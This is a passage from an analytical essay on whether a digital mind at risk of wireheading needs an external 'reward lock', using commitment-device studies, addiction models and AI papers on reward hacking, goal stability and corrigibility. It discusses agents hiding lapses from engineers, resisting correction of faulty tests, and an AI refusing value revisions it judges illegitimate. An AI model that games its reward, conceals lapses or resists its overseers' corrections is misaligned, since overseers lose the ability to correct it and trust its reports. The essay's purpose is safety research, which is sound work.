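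They add that few people could resist every time. Suppose that someone resists a temptation 95 per cent of the time, and that each occasion is independent. The chance of giving in at least once in 50 occasions is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

An ideally rational mind would not slip at random in this way. But if temptation changed its preferences, even briefly, it could deliberately give in while the change lasted.

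The animal and human cases establish that a reward system can produce a strong pull towards something the agent neither enjoys nor approves of, but they do not show that this must happen. Other theories of addiction put more weight on withdrawal, habit or poor impulse control, and each of these probably plays some part. An artificial mind might have no equivalent of dopamine, and its designers might keep its learned valuations separate from its planner.

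Some evidence suggests that a commitment device can also reduce the craving itself. Flight attendants who smoke typically feel no craving for most of a long flight, when they know they can't smoke, but begin to crave a cigarette as landing approaches. If this holds more widely, a commitment device works best when the person bound by it is sure it will hold. The family of Portenoy's patient may have sustained her craving by returning the stimulator whenever she demanded it.

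### Savings accounts and smoking deposits

Economists have tested commitment devices on much milder temptations. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, offered 710 clients of a Philippine bank an account from which they could not withdraw until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. The account paid no extra interest, so the restriction was its only special feature. Of these clients, 202 (28 per cent) opened one. After a year, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more in the group assigned to receive the offer than in a control group, even though most people assigned to the offer never opened the account.

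*Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) reports a trial that offered Philippine smokers a deposit account. They would get their money back after six months only if they passed a urine test for nicotine; otherwise it went to charity. Only 11 per cent signed up. Smokers who received the offer were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who did not, and the effect persisted in a surprise test at 12 months. If the offer helped only those who accepted it, it raised their chance of quitting by about 27 percentage points (3 divided by 0.11). About two-thirds of those who signed up still failed the test and lost their money.

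In a larger American trial, *Randomized Trial of Four Financial-Incentive Programs for Smoking Cessation*, Halpern, French and colleagues (2015) compared deposits with plain rewards. They offered some smokers up to $800 for quitting. Others could receive the same total, but $150 of it was their own money, which they would lose if they kept smoking. Ninety per cent of those offered the reward accepted it, compared with 13.7 per cent of those offered the deposit. After six months, 15.7 per cent of those offered rewards had stopped smoking, compared with 10.2 per cent of those offered deposits and 6 per cent of those who received the usual help. Yet among people who would have accepted either offer, Halpern and colleagues estimated that deposits raised the quit rate by 13.2 percentage points more than rewards did.

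Most of the smokers offered a deposit went on smoking, so low take-up does not show that those who declined could manage by resolve. People who do sign up may also misjudge what they need. In *When Commitment Fails*, John (2020) studied another Philippine savings plan, in which clients promised to make regular deposits and chose their own penalty for missing them. About a quarter accepted the offer, and 55 per cent of them defaulted and paid the penalty. John suggests that many had chosen penalties too small to change their behaviour. They foresaw the temptation but underestimated it, which places them between naive and sophisticated choosers.

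In *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2022), Carrera, Royer and colleagues found a different kind of error in an experiment with 1,248 gym members. About half of those who took up a contract to visit the gym more often also took up one to visit it less often. The two choices together are hard to explain as a considered response to a self-control problem. Demand for the contracts fell when the researchers gave people information that made them more aware of their own inconsistency.

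An ideally rational mind would not sign contracts out of confusion, but it could still make the mistake that John describes. Even if it updates correctly, the digital mind has little evidence about how it would behave after a long period with the signal turned up. It might ask for a restraint that would hold against the temptation it expects and then face a much stronger temptation. The trials also differ from its situation because most of them penalize giving in. A smoker who has put down a deposit can still buy cigarettes, whereas a lock would remove the option.

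In *Alcohol and Self-Control*, Schilbach (2019) tested whether sobriety can reduce the need for such restraints. Schilbach gave 229 cycle-rickshaw drivers in the Indian city of Chennai a savings account for three weeks and paid some of them for arriving sober. The payments increased daytime sobriety by 33 per cent and savings by about 60 per cent. More than half of the drivers were willing to give up money to have their payments depend on staying sober. Some drivers' accounts also restricted withdrawals, which made less difference to those who were paid to be sober.

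Protecting the digital mind's judgement could partly replace a lock if a raised signal would cloud that judgement, as alcohol clouded the drivers'. But if the signal would instead give the mind new goals and leave its judgement intact, good judgement would only help it pursue those goals.

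## When resolve is enough and when a lock is needed

Resolve may not be enough even if the digital mind's judgement stays sound. It may fail on one occasion out of many, or it may hold every time but use up attention and computing time that the research needs. Economists have modelled both problems, and their models suggest a rough test of whether a lock is worth using.

### The cost of resisting

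In *Temptation and Self-Control*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2001) describe a woman choosing where to have lunch. In the morning she prefers a vegetarian dish, but she knows that by lunchtime she will crave a hamburger. At a restaurant that serves both, she may resist the hamburger and order the vegetarian dish. She would still rather eat the same dish at a restaurant that has no hamburgers.

In standard decision theory this makes no sense. A menu is worth as much as its best item, so removing an item she won't order changes nothing. Gul and Pesendorfer value a menu A by a different formula:

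U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

Both x and y range over the items on the menu. The function u measures how good an item is when it is the only one on the menu, and v measures how tempting it is. She picks the item with the highest u + v. If that isn't the most tempting item, the difference in v between the two is the cost of self-control.

In the earlier decision about the lock, abstaining with the control open was worth 10 to the digital mind today, the lock 8 and a lapse 3. Let v be 0 for abstaining and t for a lapse. The mind compares 10 with 3 + t, so it abstains as long as t is below 7. But resisting the lapse lowers the value of abstaining by t, so leaving the control open is worth only 10 − t. The lock is still worth 8, so it is better once t is above 2.

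If t is 5, for example, the mind will resist every time, but the open control is worth 5 to it and the lock is worth 8, so it should ask for the lock even though it would never have lapsed. If t is 9, the mind gives in, and the open control is worth 3.

A penalty is a poor substitute for a lock in this model. Suppose t is 9 and the engineers fine the mind 3 for a lapse, without making the lapse any less tempting. A lapse now scores 0 + 9, which is less than 10, so the mind abstains. But resisting lowers its payoff by 9, to 1, which is less than it got by giving in before the fine.

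In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, the woman at lunch has one set of preferences throughout, so removing a temptation makes her better off. In Strotz's model, the earlier and later selves disagree, so removing an option is a clear gain only if it makes every self better off. Gul and Pesendorfer's model therefore avoids the dispute over whether the earlier self's values should count for more. It also covers the limiting case in which temptation is impossible to resist and the person always takes the most tempting option, as in Strotz's model.

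Some evidence suggests that people are like this. In *Eliciting Temptation and Self-Control Through Menu Choices*, Toussaert (2018) asked laboratory subjects whether they wanted access to a tempting story. Their preferences were carried out at random, so some people who had wanted the story out of reach had to face it anyway. Judging by their choices between menus, a quarter to a third of the subjects wanted the temptation removed but expected to resist it, and virtually all of them did resist it.

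In five studies, Raio and Glimcher (2021) measured the cost of self-control by how much people would pay to avoid a temptation. The amount appeared to depend on stress, incentives and how much the strength of the temptation varied. Designers of an artificial mind would have to find out whether it could resist temptation without extra computation or would spend computing time suppressing the same plan at every encounter.

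### When a cue decides

In the lunch example, a good enough reason always outweighs the craving. Bernheim and Rangel (2004), in *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, start from the premise that addicts often take a drug by mistake. In their model, a person in a "cold" state weighs the consequences before choosing. A cue, such as a place the person associates with the drug, can trigger a "hot" state, in which they take the drug regardless of what they judge best. Experience with the drug makes people more sensitive to cues, but they understand this and can plan around it while they are in the cold state.

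Neither resolve nor a penalty helps in the hot state, because the person is no longer acting on reasons. Only removing the option works.

Loewenstein (1996), in *Out of Control*, gives a less mechanical account. People in the grip of a craving or another visceral state often knowingly act against their own interest. Loewenstein quotes the addiction researcher Avrum Goldstein, who held that a decision to use the drug, however vague, always precedes a relapse. Whichever account is right, the digital mind's reward machinery may sometimes determine what it does, either by bypassing its judgement or by changing it.

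An agent's wish for a lock does not reveal whether it fears giving in or only finds resisting unpleasant. Dekel and Lipman (2012) prove in *Costly Self-Control and Random Self-Indulgence* that for every agent of Gul and Pesendorfer's kind, there is another that gives each menu the same value as the first agent does but sometimes gives in. The digital mind with t = 3, for example, always abstains, and the open control is worth 10 − 3 = 7.

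Now take a second mind that pays nothing to resist but whose temptation varies in strength. On each occasion, chance picks a number a between 0 and 1, and the mind chooses the option with the higher v + a × u. It abstains if 10a is at least 3 + 3a, which means that a must be at least 3/7. So it lapses three times in seven, and the open control is worth

4/7 × 10 + 3/7 × 3 = 7

Both minds would give up the same amount to get a lock, so an engineer could tell them apart only by watching what they do while the control is unlocked.

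### A test with invented numbers

A single calculation can cover both problems. Its numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real system. An encounter is any occasion when the mind could open the control.

- p is the chance, at each encounter, that the reward machinery decides what the mind does.
- n is the number of encounters.
- L is the loss from a lapse.
- c is the cost of resisting once.
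- K is the total cost of the lock, including any errors that it freezes in.

Assume that the first lapse is final and that p is the same at every encounter, whatever happened before. The chance of getting through all n encounters without a lapse is (1 − p)ⁿ. A mind that relies on resolve can therefore expect to lose

L × [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ] + c × R

where R is the number of times it can expect to resist before it lapses or the encounters run out. If p is 0, R equals n. Otherwise, R is (1 − p) × [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ]/p. The lock is worth having if the expected loss is greater than K.

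With n = 1,000, L = 100 and K = 25, the results are:

| p | c | Expected loss from relying on resolve | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Resolve |
| 0.0001 | 0 | 9.5 | Resolve |
| 0.001 | 0 | 63 | Lock |
| 0 | 0.02 | 20 | Resolve |
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 28.5 | Lock |

If p and c are both zero, the mind loses nothing by relying on resolve, and any lock with a drawback leaves it worse off. This is the case of an ideally rational agent with fixed goals, and the test gives the same result as the earlier theorems about such an agent.

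Two small problems can justify the lock together even when neither would alone, as with a one in 10,000 chance of lapsing and a loss of 0.02 from each act of resistance. At that chance of lapsing, the lock becomes the better choice once the loss from each act of resistance exceeds about 0.016.

If resisting takes no effort, the lock is worth having once p exceeds about 0.00029, or one in 3,500. The number of encounters matters as much as the chance of failing at each one. A mind with p = 0.0001 can do without the lock for 1,000 encounters but not for 3,000. If the lock does more harm than a lapse would (K > L), no value of p can justify it unless resisting takes effort too.

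The mind is unlikely to know p exactly. Suppose that c is 0 and the mind thinks p is either 0.0001 or 0.001. It should ask for the lock if it thinks the higher figure is more than about 29 per cent likely. A clean record may not settle the choice. If the mind starts out thinking the two figures equally likely and gets through 1,000 encounters without a lapse, it should still give the higher one a probability of about 29 per cent, which leaves the decision about the next 1,000 encounters almost evenly balanced.

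The mind also cannot work out p by asking what the best policy would be. In Metoyer's experiments, the learner needed restraint even though the best policy did not.

### Learning, irreversibility and damage

The test treats the first lapse as the end of the research. Many lapses are less serious, and for those the main concern is how one lapse affects the chance of another.

Suppose that p is 0.001, resisting causes no loss, and a lapse causes a loss of only 10, after which the mind goes back to work. If lapses leave p unchanged, the mind can expect one lapse over 1,000 encounters, for a loss of 10. If it learns from its first lapse and never has a second, the expected loss falls to 6.3. In both cases it is better off without a lock that causes a loss of 25. But if the first lapse raises p to 0.1, the expected loss is about 374.

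Research on addiction supports both possibilities. Bernheim and Rangel assume that experience sensitises people to cues, which would raise p. *Cue-Triggered Addiction and Natural Recovery* extends their model to explain why many addicts recover without treatment. It adds an appraisal process based on past experience and expected consequences. As users age, this process makes the drug less rewarding and strengthens their cognitive control, which would lower p. The digital mind can't count on learning this way, because a raised signal also rewards whatever the mind was doing when it lapsed.

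Irreversibility raises L. Suppose the engineers would notice nine lapses out of ten and could then restore the mind and fix the cause for a total cost of 5. The tenth lapse would still cost 100. The average loss from a lapse is then

0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 100 = 14.5

This is less than the loss the lock would cause, so if resisting has no downside, the mind shouldn't ask for a lock even if it is certain to lapse. The estimate has to allow for a mind that doesn't want to be restored. Ring and Orseau's reward-maximising agent would protect its code to keep wireheading, and it might also hide its lapse from the engineers.

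The third complication is that even encounters that end well might weaken the mind's resolve, for instance because routine diagnostics keep raising its valuation of the control. Suppose that p starts at 0.0001 and rises by one in a million at each encounter. After 1,000 encounters, p is only about 0.0011, but the total expected loss is about 45 instead of 9.5. A mind that measured p at the beginning and assumed it would stay the same would wrongly decide against the lock.

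Damage may also stop the mind from noticing that something is wrong, or from acting on what it notices. Portenoy's patient asked for limits and then demanded her stimulator back. A lock is most useful if it is put in place before the damage starts, while the mind can still judge whether it needs one.

Accepting a lock takes some resolve too. *Commitments and Weak Resolve* (Kopylov and Noor, 2016) extends Gul and Pesendorfer's model from two periods to three. The agent starts out confident about her long-term goals. In the middle period, when she must accept or refuse a commitment, she temporarily doubts those goals and how hard it will be to control herself. She may therefore refuse the commitment and later give in to the temptation. If the digital mind might have similar doubts, it should ask for the lock while it is confident, and the engineers shouldn't make it confirm the request several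 times over the following months.

### Avoiding the temptation

Stanford Magazine describes two gamblers in treatment. One used a lock by calling a casino and having himself put on its list of banned clients. The other stopped listening to sports radio and reading about sports, because they made him want to bet.

This kind of avoidance reduces the number of encounters. Suppose p is 0.001 and resisting involves no loss of its own, so the digital mind's expected loss from relying on resolve is 63. If it arranges its work so that it comes near the control 100 times instead of 1,000, the expected loss falls to 9.5. Avoidance is then better than the lock if the avoidance itself loses less than 15.5, the difference between the lock's 25 and 9.5. It also leaves the control available for legitimate uses, and the mind can stop avoiding the control at once if circumstances change.

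Avoidance works better than a lock when the temptation is easy to stay away from and has little to do with the agent's work. A gambler can live without sports radio, but the digital mind may need regular diagnostics to do its research, in which case each one it skips sets back its work. Avoidance also takes continued effort, because the second gambler has to leave the radio off every day, whereas a casino that enforces its ban will turn the first gambler away even if he has decided to play that evening.

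Designers can also build avoidance into an agent's beliefs. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, study an agent whose actual rewards always lie between 0 and 1 but which believes a very large negative reward is possible. After a period of consistently high rewards, the agent becomes wary of new schemes.

Suppose, for example, that the agent can rely on a reward of 0.9 for its usual behaviour. A new scheme would probably give it 1, but the agent sees a one in 5,000 chance of a reward of −1,000. The scheme's expected reward is about 0.8, so the agent rejects it. Even without a lock, this wariness could keep the digital mind from using an untried control. But it could also keep the mind from running an untried experiment, and it protects the mind only while it still chooses by expected reward. It would have no effect in Bernheim and Rangel's hot state.

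### Repairing the reward machinery

A more ambitious remedy is to edit the reward machinery until it supports the goals the mind endorses. This reduces p, and it also reduces c if it makes the control less tempting.

An early paper, *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, proposes an agent that treats its reward signal as evidence about a utility function it is trying to learn. A constraint on the agent's actions removes its incentive to tamper with the signal. Like the other remedies that work through an agent's choices, this would not stop the agent from learning a bad habit by accident.

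*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) describes a system that checks experiences before the agent learns from them. When a reward differs markedly from the agent's prediction, the system trains two copies of the agent for a while, one with the new experience and one without. It then scores both copies' behaviour by the agent's current estimates of reward and value, and discards the experience if the copy that learned from it scores lower.

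In one test world, an agent gets a reward for moving a box up. A faulty cell at the bottom gives five times as much reward, but pressing it moves the box down. An ordinary learner presses the cell repeatedly. With the check, the agent rejects experiences that would lead it to press the cell and keeps moving the box up. Across seven tasks, four in grid worlds and three with simulated robots, agents with the check did about as well as agents trained on the true reward.

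The check has to look far enough ahead, because a version that compared the agent before and after a single step of learning did not reliably prevent the bad behaviour. One step barely changes what the agent does, and by the time its behaviour changes, its estimates of value already favour the new behaviour. Similarly, the digital mind's first diagnostic raised the valuation of the control without changing what the mind did next, so a one-step check would have allowed it.

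For an agent that still has a lot to learn, this kind of repair has a clear advantage over freezing everything. In the robot tasks, agents that stopped learning after initial training did much worse than agents that kept learning under the check. Opryshko and colleagues also tried dropping the check and freezing only the model that predicts reward. This matched training on the true reward in five of the seven tasks but failed badly where the frozen model contained errors that belong in K under the test.

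The repair depends on the agent having good values to begin with. Opryshko and colleagues first trained their agents on experiences that contained no cheating, and without this training the check did not help. If an agent already values the wrong thing, the check may preserve the error. Their example is a boat-racing program that learned to collect boosts instead of following the track. If such a program has already learned to predict a reward for boosts, the check won't reject behaviour that exploits them.

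They also prove that if the agent's estimate of any policy's performance is never off by more than ε, then learning from an accepted experience leaves it at most 2ε worse off than ignoring that experience would have. The guarantee covers one experience at a time, so small losses could still add up. The check also made training on the robot tasks take 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

Africa and Ting doubt that better rewards are enough to stop wireheading. Engineers can fix a reward that measures the wrong thing, but to stop an agent from interfering with the measurement, they argue, the agent must have no control over its reward signal and no way to gain any. By that standard, even a reward signal that measures exactly the right thing needs a lock if the agent could gain control of it.

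In the test, repair and avoidance give much the same result when resisting adds no loss. Cutting p from 0.001 to 0.0001 over 1,000 encounters leaves an expected loss of 9.5, the same as cutting the encounters to 100. The results differ when each act of resistance adds 0.02 to the loss. Avoidance then leaves a loss of about 11, because the mind has fewer occasions to resist. A repair that makes lapses rarer but leaves the control as tempting as before leaves a loss of 28.5, which is more than the lock imposes, even if the repair itself imposes none. It therefore helps to know which of Dekel and Lipman's two minds one is dealing with.

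Repair is better than a lock when engineers can check the result against the endorsed goals, when the machinery has faults that a lock would preserve, and when the mind still needs to learn. A lock is better when nobody can tell whether a repair has worked until after a lapse, or when the mind could undo the repair as easily as it could open the control. Engineers can also combine the two, keeping the lock in place while they work on the machinery.

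### Does the ideal case matter?

An ideally rational mind always does what it judges best. One could object that its reward machinery therefore never determines its choices, so p is zero by definition and any mind with p above zero is not ideally rational. The ideal case would then be trivial, and we could conclude nothing from it about real minds.

This is right about Bernheim and Rangel's hot state, in which a person acts against their own judgement. But p also covers occasions when the machinery changes what the mind judges best, which ideal rationality in the thin sense does not rule out. It also doesn't clearly rule out disutility from resisting, since Gul and Pesendorfer's chooser has stable preferences and follows them.

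A stricter definition of ideal rationality could require that nothing outside an agent's reasoning ever changes its goals. An ideally rational agent would then never need a lock against such changes, but only because the definition rules them out. A digital mind would still have to find out whether it met the definition.

The ideal case is also a misleading guide to nearly ideal minds. A nearly ideal mind has almost no need of a lock over a fixed number of encounters, but tiny chances of a lapse add up as encounters accumulate, just as tiny chances of a hardware fault do. If a mind with a one in a million chance of lapsing at each encounter came near the control 1,000 times a day, its expected loss would reach 63 in less than three years. For resolve to be enough, p multiplied by n has to be small, and a long-lived mind can fail that condition while being more reliable than any human.

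An agent can reason well and still ask for a lock. The people in Bernheim and Rangel's model make mistakes in a hot state, but they plan for those mistakes in a cold state, and their planning is sound. The digital mind could likewise ask for the lock after correctly estimating p and comparing the expected loss with K.

Part of the objection is correct, because no theory of rationality can supply the value of p for a real mind. Engineers would have to estimate it from how the mind behaves with the control in reach. They risk causing the lapse they are trying to predict if they use the working control, and if they use a decoy, they have to be sure that the mind can't tell it from the real one.

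## How a reward lock works and what it costs

Whether a lock is worth having depends partly on its total cost, K, which depends on how the engineers build the lock. They can never repair a control they weld shut, but if they give someone a key, they have to trust that person.

### The parts of a lock

The designer of a lock for a digital mind must decide which component it protects, who or what holds the key, what has to happen before it opens, how long it lasts and whom it binds. Ulysses had ropes restrain his body, and only his, for one stretch of the voyage. His crew could untie him, and they did so once the ship was out of earshot of the Sirens.

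The obvious component to protect is the control that sets the reward signal. But the diagnostic did its harm through the learning rule, which raised the mind's valuation of opening the control from 0 to 1. The engineers had a good reason to open the control that day, so a lock that allowed diagnostics would have allowed the harm as well. A better lock would also cover the learning rule and hold the learning rate at 0 whenever the control is open. The new valuation would then be

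0 + 0 × (10 − 0) = 0

The mind would learn nothing from the diagnostic, whether useful or harmful.

Ulysses' release depended on the ship's position, which he couldn't change by pleading. A release rule that depends on what the mind says is weaker, because by then the reward machinery may have changed what the mind wants to say. Portenoy's patient got her stimulator back by demanding it. The engineers could instead tie the release to a date or to an inspection by someone else.

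A short lock preserves a mistake for less time, but it also covers fewer encounters with the control. A lock that expires unless the mind renews it requires the mind to want it again at every renewal. If the lock instead stays until the engineers lift it, a moment of doubt does no harm, but nobody is required to check whether the lock is still needed.

A lock may also have to cover copies. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent instance as an agent running for a particular user, with its own history, tools and memory, and proposes IDs that would let others tell instances apart. A lock that engineers attach to one instance doesn't bind a second copy of the digital mind, but if they attach it to the control, it binds every copy and successor that uses that control.

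### Four ways to restrict the control

A permanent block prevents anyone from ever opening the control. It suits only the few components that will never need repair.

A delay lets the mind ask for a change but makes it wait. Suppose the mind discounts steeply, as people do in Ainslie's example, and divides the value of anything by one plus the number of days until it arrives. A research result worth 200 is due in three days, so it counts as 50 today. The mind would give up the result for a raised signal worth 100 if it could have the signal at once. But if the control takes more than one day to respond, the raised signal counts as less than 50, and the mind leaves the control alone. With a two-day delay, for example, the signal counts as 100/3, or about 33.

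A delay protects much less against a lasting change of goals, because the mind will still want the raised signal when the wait is over. But it gives the engineers time to notice the request and find out what caused it.

The penalty for each use has to be large enough. A small penalty barely helped Metoyer's agents, while one ten times larger let every run succeed. The mind also has to care about what it loses. If the engineers take computing time from a mind that has lost interest in research, it may not care.

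Giving the key to another party is the most flexible arrangement, since that party can allow a repair and refuse a lapse. Its value depends on how well the key holder can tell the two apart, and on whether the holder will keep refusing lapses.

| Restriction | Against a brief temptation | Against a lasting change of goals | Later repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent block | Works | Works | Impossible |
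| Delay | Works if the temptation passes or the wait makes it less attractive | Gives a warning | Possible after the wait |
| Price on each use | Works if the price is high enough | Works only if the mind still values what it pays | Possible at a price |
| Key held by another party | Works if the holder refuses | Works if the holder keeps refusing | Possible if the holder agrees |

The engineers can combine these restrictions. For example, they could hold the key themselves and still delay every change by a week, which would protect the mind from their own hasty decisions.

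### Why part of the lock has to be outside the mind

If the digital mind can edit its own code, it can add a line that forbids it to open the control, but it can also delete that line whenever it chooses. The line is therefore no more binding than a resolution. The same is true of any safeguard inside a part that the mind can rebuild. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine can rewrite even the routine that decides on rewrites. A lock on a mind like that needs at least one part that somebody else controls.

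Chan and colleagues make a similar distinction between changing an agent, for instance by training it, and building infrastructure around it, which they compare to the difference between driver training and traffic lights. Their proposals include oversight layers, which let a person intervene in what an agent does, and rollbacks, which help undo its actions. Both are useful even if few organisations adopt them, so the engineers could put them around the digital mind without waiting for a common standard.

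While the mind still has its original goal, it has no reason to object to the lock. It wants its successors to do research too, so it would help the engineers extend the lock to them. The part of the lock outside the mind becomes essential only if the mind's goals change and it stops cooperating.

### GOLEM

GOLEM (Goal-Oriented LEarning Meta-Architecture) is a design for a system that can rewrite most of itself while a few fixed parts preserve its goals. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel first sketched it in a blog post, *Chinese Parent Theorem* (2010), and presented it more fully in *GOLEM* (2014).

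An operating program controls what the system does, and a searcher looks for better programs. For each candidate, a predictor estimates how likely it is to lead to each possible future, and a goal evaluator scores how well each future meets the goal. A metaprogram then installs the candidate with the highest expected score. The metaprogram also looks for better searchers and predictors. A tester judges each new predictor by how well it would have predicted events in the system's stored history.

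Suppose the digital mind worked like this, and the evaluator gave 1 to any future in which someone solves the biology problem and 0 to every other future. If the current program had a 0.5 chance of success, the metaprogram would replace it with one that had a 0.6 chance. It would reject a program that turned up the reward signal and had only a 0.1 chance of success, however high the signal went.

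In the 2010 version, the goal evaluator is separate from the system that modifies itself. A friend of Goertzel's compared it to a traditional Chinese parent who keeps reminding a child of its original goals. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), also by Goertzel, distinguishes two forms of the design. In a fixed GOLEM, the metaprogram, the tester, the evaluator and the structure of the stored history never change, while in an adaptive GOLEM everything can change with experience. Goertzel expects the fixed form to be easier to prove safe and the adaptive form to learn better. He also finds it peculiar to constrain an advanced system permanently with requirements that far less advanced ones wrote.

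A fixed GOLEM is a lock that nobody can ever open. It binds every program the system will ever run, because the metaprogram selects them all.

Goertzel conjectured in 2010 that such a system would keep its architecture while pursuing its goal, provided that the goal includes keeping the architecture, the evaluator works correctly, and nobody interferes with the hardware. He posted the conjecture without finishing a proof, and the 2014 paper offers an informal argument. When a reader said that the first thing to prove was that the system wouldn't wirehead, Goertzel replied that it could do so only by changing its architecture or its evaluator. A proof that these stay the same would also rule out wireheading.

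This reply is plausible for wireheading by self-modification, because the evaluator scores predicted futures rather than a reward signal. It is less convincing for the kind of false observations Ring and Orseau studied. If the stored history contained false readings, a predictor could pass the tester's checks and still be wrong about the world, and the evaluator would then score futures that were not going to happen.

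The design also leaves open who sets the evaluator's goals. If the evaluator is a GOLEM, it needs its own evaluator, and Goertzel accepts that the series must end with something built differently, such as a human or fixed code. He suspects that preserving a formally defined goal is easier than building an evaluator that updates the goal as the world changes and still keeps to its spirit, since people will disagree about what the spirit is. He did not intend the design to last forever, and suggested in reply to another reader that it might need to last only long enough for humans to feel themselves gradually "becoming gods".

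### Goals about changing goals

By the time of *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024), Goertzel had come to doubt that locking parts of an AI against change, or having a guardian system watch over it, would work at or above the human level. He expects a system with some fixed and many adaptable parts to adapt around the fixed ones. Human goals are ambiguous and keep changing, so an exact copy of them may not be consistent. A guardian system would also need good motives of its own to be reliable.

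Goertzel prefers to give a system metagoals, which are goals about how its other goals may change. One kind aims at stable goals and relies on the contraction mapping theorem. Under this theorem, if a rule brings any two points closer together by at least a fixed proportion at every step, applying it repeatedly leads toward the same final point wherever you start.

For example, suppose the digital mind gives biology a weight between 0 and 1, and each time it revises itself, a weight of x becomes 0.4 + 0.5x. A mind that starts at 1 moves to 0.9, then 0.85, then 0.825. A mind that starts at 0.2 moves to 0.5, then 0.65, then 0.725. Both approach 0.8 and then hardly change. This also shows a limitation, because the mind that started at 1 settles on a goal it did not start with.

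The other kind of metagoal allows goals to change at a moderate pace. This prevents sudden changes, but small revisions can still add up to a large one. If each revision can remove 1 per cent of the remaining weight on biology, 100 revisions can leave about 37 per cent of the original weight. Goertzel also suggests combining the two kinds, so that a system holds its goals stable when it is very uncertain and lets them develop when that seems safe. He describes the mathematics as a sketch.

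A metagoal is part of the mind that holds it, so it works more like resolve than like a lock. If the reward machinery can change the digital mind's interest in biology, it might also change the mind's metagoal.

### What fixed goals cost

Everitt and colleagues list three problems with their realistic agent, one of which is that it resists correction. Suppose the engineers told the digital mind to find an answer that passes a set of tests, then discovered that the tests were faulty. If the mind's goal is to pass those tests, it has a reason to stop the engineers from replacing them.

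Researchers call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with its designers' attempts to correct it or shut it down. In a 2015 paper, Nate Soares and others also wanted a corrigible agent to pass this property on to any agents it builds. A lock that protects the goal against everyone prevents the engineers from replacing faulty tests. If the lock binds only the mind, the engineers can still replace the tests, even when the mind would prefer they didn't.

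Another problem is that the agent may stop learning about values. Suppose its present goal is to cure disease A, and the engineers plan to change the goal to curing disease B if they find that patients need that cure more. A future spent on B is worth nothing by the agent's present goal, so the agent would prefer to make itself unable to learn.

The engineers can avoid this by giving the mind a single lasting goal, to cure whichever disease patients most need cured, and leaving it to find out which one that is. Suppose it thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that disease A is the right one, and that curing the right disease is worth 1 and any other cure is worth 0. Committing to A now is worth 0.6, while finding out first and curing the right disease is worth 1, so the mind wants to keep learning. A lock that fixed its beliefs about patients as well as its goal would remove this benefit.

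The agent may also stop exploring. Some learning systems occasionally choose at random so that they don't get stuck with a mistaken picture of the world. Suppose the mind expects its usual method to succeed 60 per cent of the time and a randomly chosen method to succeed 40 per cent of the time. If it chooses at random once in every ten experiments, its expected success rate is

0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58

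This is lower than 0.6, so the mind has a reason to delete the random choices. If it does, it might never discover an untried method that would work 90 per cent of the time. A lock could make this less likely, because a mind that can't edit the routine that makes it explore will keep trying new methods.

### When to refuse a revision

A mind that accepts every correction is only as safe as the people who correct it. Chang (2026), in *Architectural Wisdom*, proposes a governance layer above an AI system's ordinary reasoning that accepts some revisions of the system's values and refuses others. It should accept those made through legitimate, human-governed procedures. Using Odysseus at the mast as his model, Chang argues that refusing a revision protects the system's agency if the future reviser is "predictably captured by the environment".

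Chang gives three conditions for legitimate governance: the reviser has followed the right procedure, is genuinely accountable, and shows no signs of capture. One of his examples shows why procedure alone is not enough. An institution is defrauding the public, and its chain of command forbids an employee to report this. The order is formally authorised, but the people giving it are part of the wrongdoing.

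Someone still has to apply these conditions, and every candidate has a weakness. If the digital mind applies them, it has a reason to find signs of capture in anyone who wants to change its goal. If the engineers judge their own requests, captured engineers will go undetected. An outside body could judge both, but someone would have to check that body too, much as a GOLEM's evaluator needs an evaluator. Chang acknowledges that legitimate governance is hard to identify in captured institutions. His paper offers only cases, without formulas or experiments.

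If captured revisers are rare, even a fairly accurate judge can refuse more good revisions than bad ones. Suppose 95 of every 100 proposed revisions are legitimate and 5 come from captured revisers. A judge that detects 80 per cent of the captured ones and wrongly suspects 10 per cent of the others will refuse 4 bad revisions and 9.5 good ones, so about 70 per cent of its refusals will be mistakes. This is a strong reason not to make refusals final. Chang's design allows a reversible holding action or a wider review of the dispute, so a mistaken refusal might cause a delay of a few weeks rather than a permanent error.

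### The Russian nobleman

Capture is easier to recognise when the reviser's judgement is obviously impaired. Parfit (1973) describes a harder case in *Later selves and moral principles* and returns to it in *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984). A young Russian in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife agrees to revoke it. He asks her to promise never to agree, even if he asks her to. If he loses his ideals, he says, she should regard the man who asks as only "his corrupted later self".

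In middle age he does ask. Most of us think that a person who receives a promise can release the one who made it. An exception is when you ask a friend never to give you cigarettes and later beg for one, but Parfit explains this by saying that addiction clouds judgement. He says the same of extraordinary temptation, such as the Sirens' song. Neither exception covers the middle-aged Russian, who is thinking clearly. His earlier instruction to his wife to ignore him doesn't bind her either. If a general orders his troops to attack at dawn and disregard any later order, and then orders a retreat, they should retreat.

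Parfit thinks that the wife can still reasonably refuse if she believes she made her promise to a different person from the one now asking. On his view, the important part of a person's survival is psychological connection, such as memory, character and intention, which comes in degrees. If the connections are weak enough, we can speak of an earlier and a later self. The young man has in a sense ceased to exist, so nobody can now release her from the promise.

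Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, replies that this argument undermines the young man's own position. Parfit finds it plausible that people can bind only their present selves. If the middle-aged man is a different self, the young man had no right to sign away his inheritance. Beck adds that twenty years will have changed the wife too, so she may no longer be bound by her younger self's promise.

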